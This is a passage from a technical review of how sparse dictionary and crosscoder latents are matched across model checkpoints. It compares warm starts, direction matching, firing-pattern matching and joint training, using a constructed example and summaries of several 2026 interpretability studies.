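This solution correctly represents A as one latent with two directions, and it shows the death of E and the birth of F. But the decoder norms suggest that B1 and B2 existed from the start and that C and D still exist separately. Finding the split and the merge requires comparing the latents' directions with one another at each checkpoint.

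A more faithful solution would need nine latents, including separate ones for B before the split and for M after the merge. As with the two uses of "great", a crosscoder with a limited number of latents will tend to learn the smaller solution.

Even the correct result for A depends on the loss. Under the standard penalty, latent decoupling could split A into one latent for each checkpoint, which would look like one feature disappearing and another appearing. BatchTopK makes this split less likely.

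With only six latents, the crosscoder can't represent every feature separately. Representing B1 and B2 with one latent would lose about 3% of the total energy at the two checkpoints, while combining C and D would lose 6% and combining E and F would lose 12.5%. Merging B1 and B2 therefore gives the smallest loss, but it hides the split entirely and makes B seem to have persisted unchanged.

E and F are the pair safest from sharing a latent in an ordinary crosscoder because they fire on different tokens. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains that two features exclusive to different models can share such a latent without loss only if they always fire together at the same strength. Its block crosscoder replaces each latent with a block of several directions, so two features can share a block without meeting that condition. On artificial data with 64 shared features and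 32 exclusive to each model, it often put an exclusive feature from one model in the same block as one from the other.

### What each approach can get wrong

The perfect dictionaries in this example leave out the noise floor, which affects all of the approaches in practice.

| Approach | Where identity comes from | Typical false "same" | Typical false "different" | Can it show splits? | Control needed |
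|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Inherited number | A new feature takes over an old one's number | A surviving feature moves to another number | Not from the numbers alone | Compare the first and last firing patterns; continue training on an unchanged checkpoint |
| Matching by direction | Decoder cosine | A new feature uses an abandoned direction | A feature turns, or the new dictionary misses it | Only if a latent can have several partners | Train a second dictionary at each checkpoint; test for a rotation of the whole space |
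| Matching by firing pattern | Co-activation on fixed texts | Two features with different effects fire on the same tokens | The new dictionary misses the feature | Only if a latent can have several partners | Train a second dictionary at each checkpoint; compare causal effects |
| Joint training | One shared firing pattern | The parts of a split seem to have existed all along | One feature becomes two latents, each exclusive to one checkpoint | Only by comparing latents' directions at each checkpoint | Test each checkpoint's activations separately; check exclusive latents with Latent Scaling; repeat with another seed |

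### Studies that combined approaches

No published study seems to have run all three approaches on the same checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* compared joint training with separate dictionaries on fit and sparsity, but didn't compare which latents counted as the same under each. Three other studies from 2026 come closer in different ways.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, checked a warm start by explicit matching. They began with published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and continued training them on PaliGemma 2, a model that developers built from Gemma by adding image input. For every latent in the new dictionaries, they compared the decoder cosine with the old latent of the same number to the highest cosine with any old latent at that layer:

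| Result | Share of latents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 96.41% | 410,709 |
| Rotated in place | 3.36% | 14,295 |
| Emergent | 0.23% | 971 |
| Moved to another number | 0.00% | 0 |

Batra and colleagues conclude that latents can validly be matched by number and that splits and merges were nearly absent, since these would show up as moved or emergent latents. In the constructed example, this check could miss a merge, because latents 3 and 4 both count as preserved if they reconstruct M together. It could also miss a swap. If A and F swap numbers, neither new direction resembles any old one, so both latents count as emergent rather than moved. Such abrupt replacements can't have been common, though, because only 971 latents were emergent.

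They also repeated the warm start at eight layers with a different seed and data order. Latents with the same number in the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and fewer than 1% were closer to a latent with a different number. This agreement is far higher than Paulo and Belrose found between independent dictionaries, but both runs started from the same published dictionary. The result shows that the update is repeatable, but it doesn't show that an independent dictionary would find the same latents.

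A third test came close to comparing the approaches directly. For LLaVA-MORE, a similar model built on Llama 3.1 8B, Batra and colleagues also trained dictionaries from random starting weights. Latents with the same number in the new and original dictionaries had largely unrelated directions. This would happen even if both dictionaries contained the same features, because the numbering is arbitrary. Matching the latents first would have shown how many of the latents preserved by the warm start could also be found without it.

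The dictionary trained from scratch also yielded no useful latents for spatial reasoning. Removing its ten top-ranked latents changed accuracy on a spatial test by an average of +0.22 percentage points, compared with −10.11 for the warm-started dictionary. But all its top candidates fired on every test example, so the ranking couldn't pick out the spatial ones. The dictionaries also differed in training tokens as well as starting weights, since training from scratch included image tokens and the main warm-started dictionaries trained only on text tokens.

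Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied a frozen dictionary and crosscoders to three models before and after training on answers rated as better or worse. One of the six training methods they used, ORPO, sharply reduced the firing of a chosen latent in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, which Sinha and colleagues interpret as a weakening of features related to preferences. But rotation could also reduce the latent's firing. In the constructed example, a frozen latent for A would be zero at checkpoint 2 even though A was as strong as before.

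The crosscoders measure the angle between a latent's two directions, so they could in principle distinguish between these explanations. But they were trained on activations averaged over three layers at the last token of each prompt, while the frozen dictionary read individual layers at many tokens, so a latent in one has no direct counterpart in the other. The Llama model trained with ORPO is also a poor test of whether features survive ordinary fine-tuning because it was badly damaged, with its score on a conversation benchmark falling from 6.33 to 2.12.

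Ognev and colleagues compared joint training with matching on artificial data, where the true features were known. They planted 512 concepts in three simulated models with activations of 256, 192 and 128 numbers. With the shared dictionary, a single assignment of concepts to latents for all three models recovered as many concepts as a separate assignment for each model. The shared dictionary also recovered the concepts better than separate dictionaries, with the largest gain in the narrowest model. These results are encouraging for features that all the models share. However, the description of the test includes no splits, merges, births or deaths, so joint training's main weaknesses in the constructed example remain untested.

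Ognev and colleagues' work on real models shows that a shared feature can also look exclusive when the sample of tokens is too small. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed to be used by only one of the four models. On 100,000 tokens, 305 of these still looked exclusive, 497 were shared, and most of the rest fired too rarely to classify. Some latents also looked exclusive only because the TopK rule had not selected them in the other models. Ognev and colleagues checked 66 doubtful cases using the encoders' responses before selection and found that 41 were shared.

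They also used their method for adding models to attach an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to a frozen shared dictionary that already covered its base model. The result reconstructed the tuned model's activations as accurately as a dictionary trained for that model alone. Researchers could use this method to add later checkpoints without refitting the earlier ones. In the constructed example, the method could give A's latent a new direction, but F would have no latent unless an existing one changed its role.
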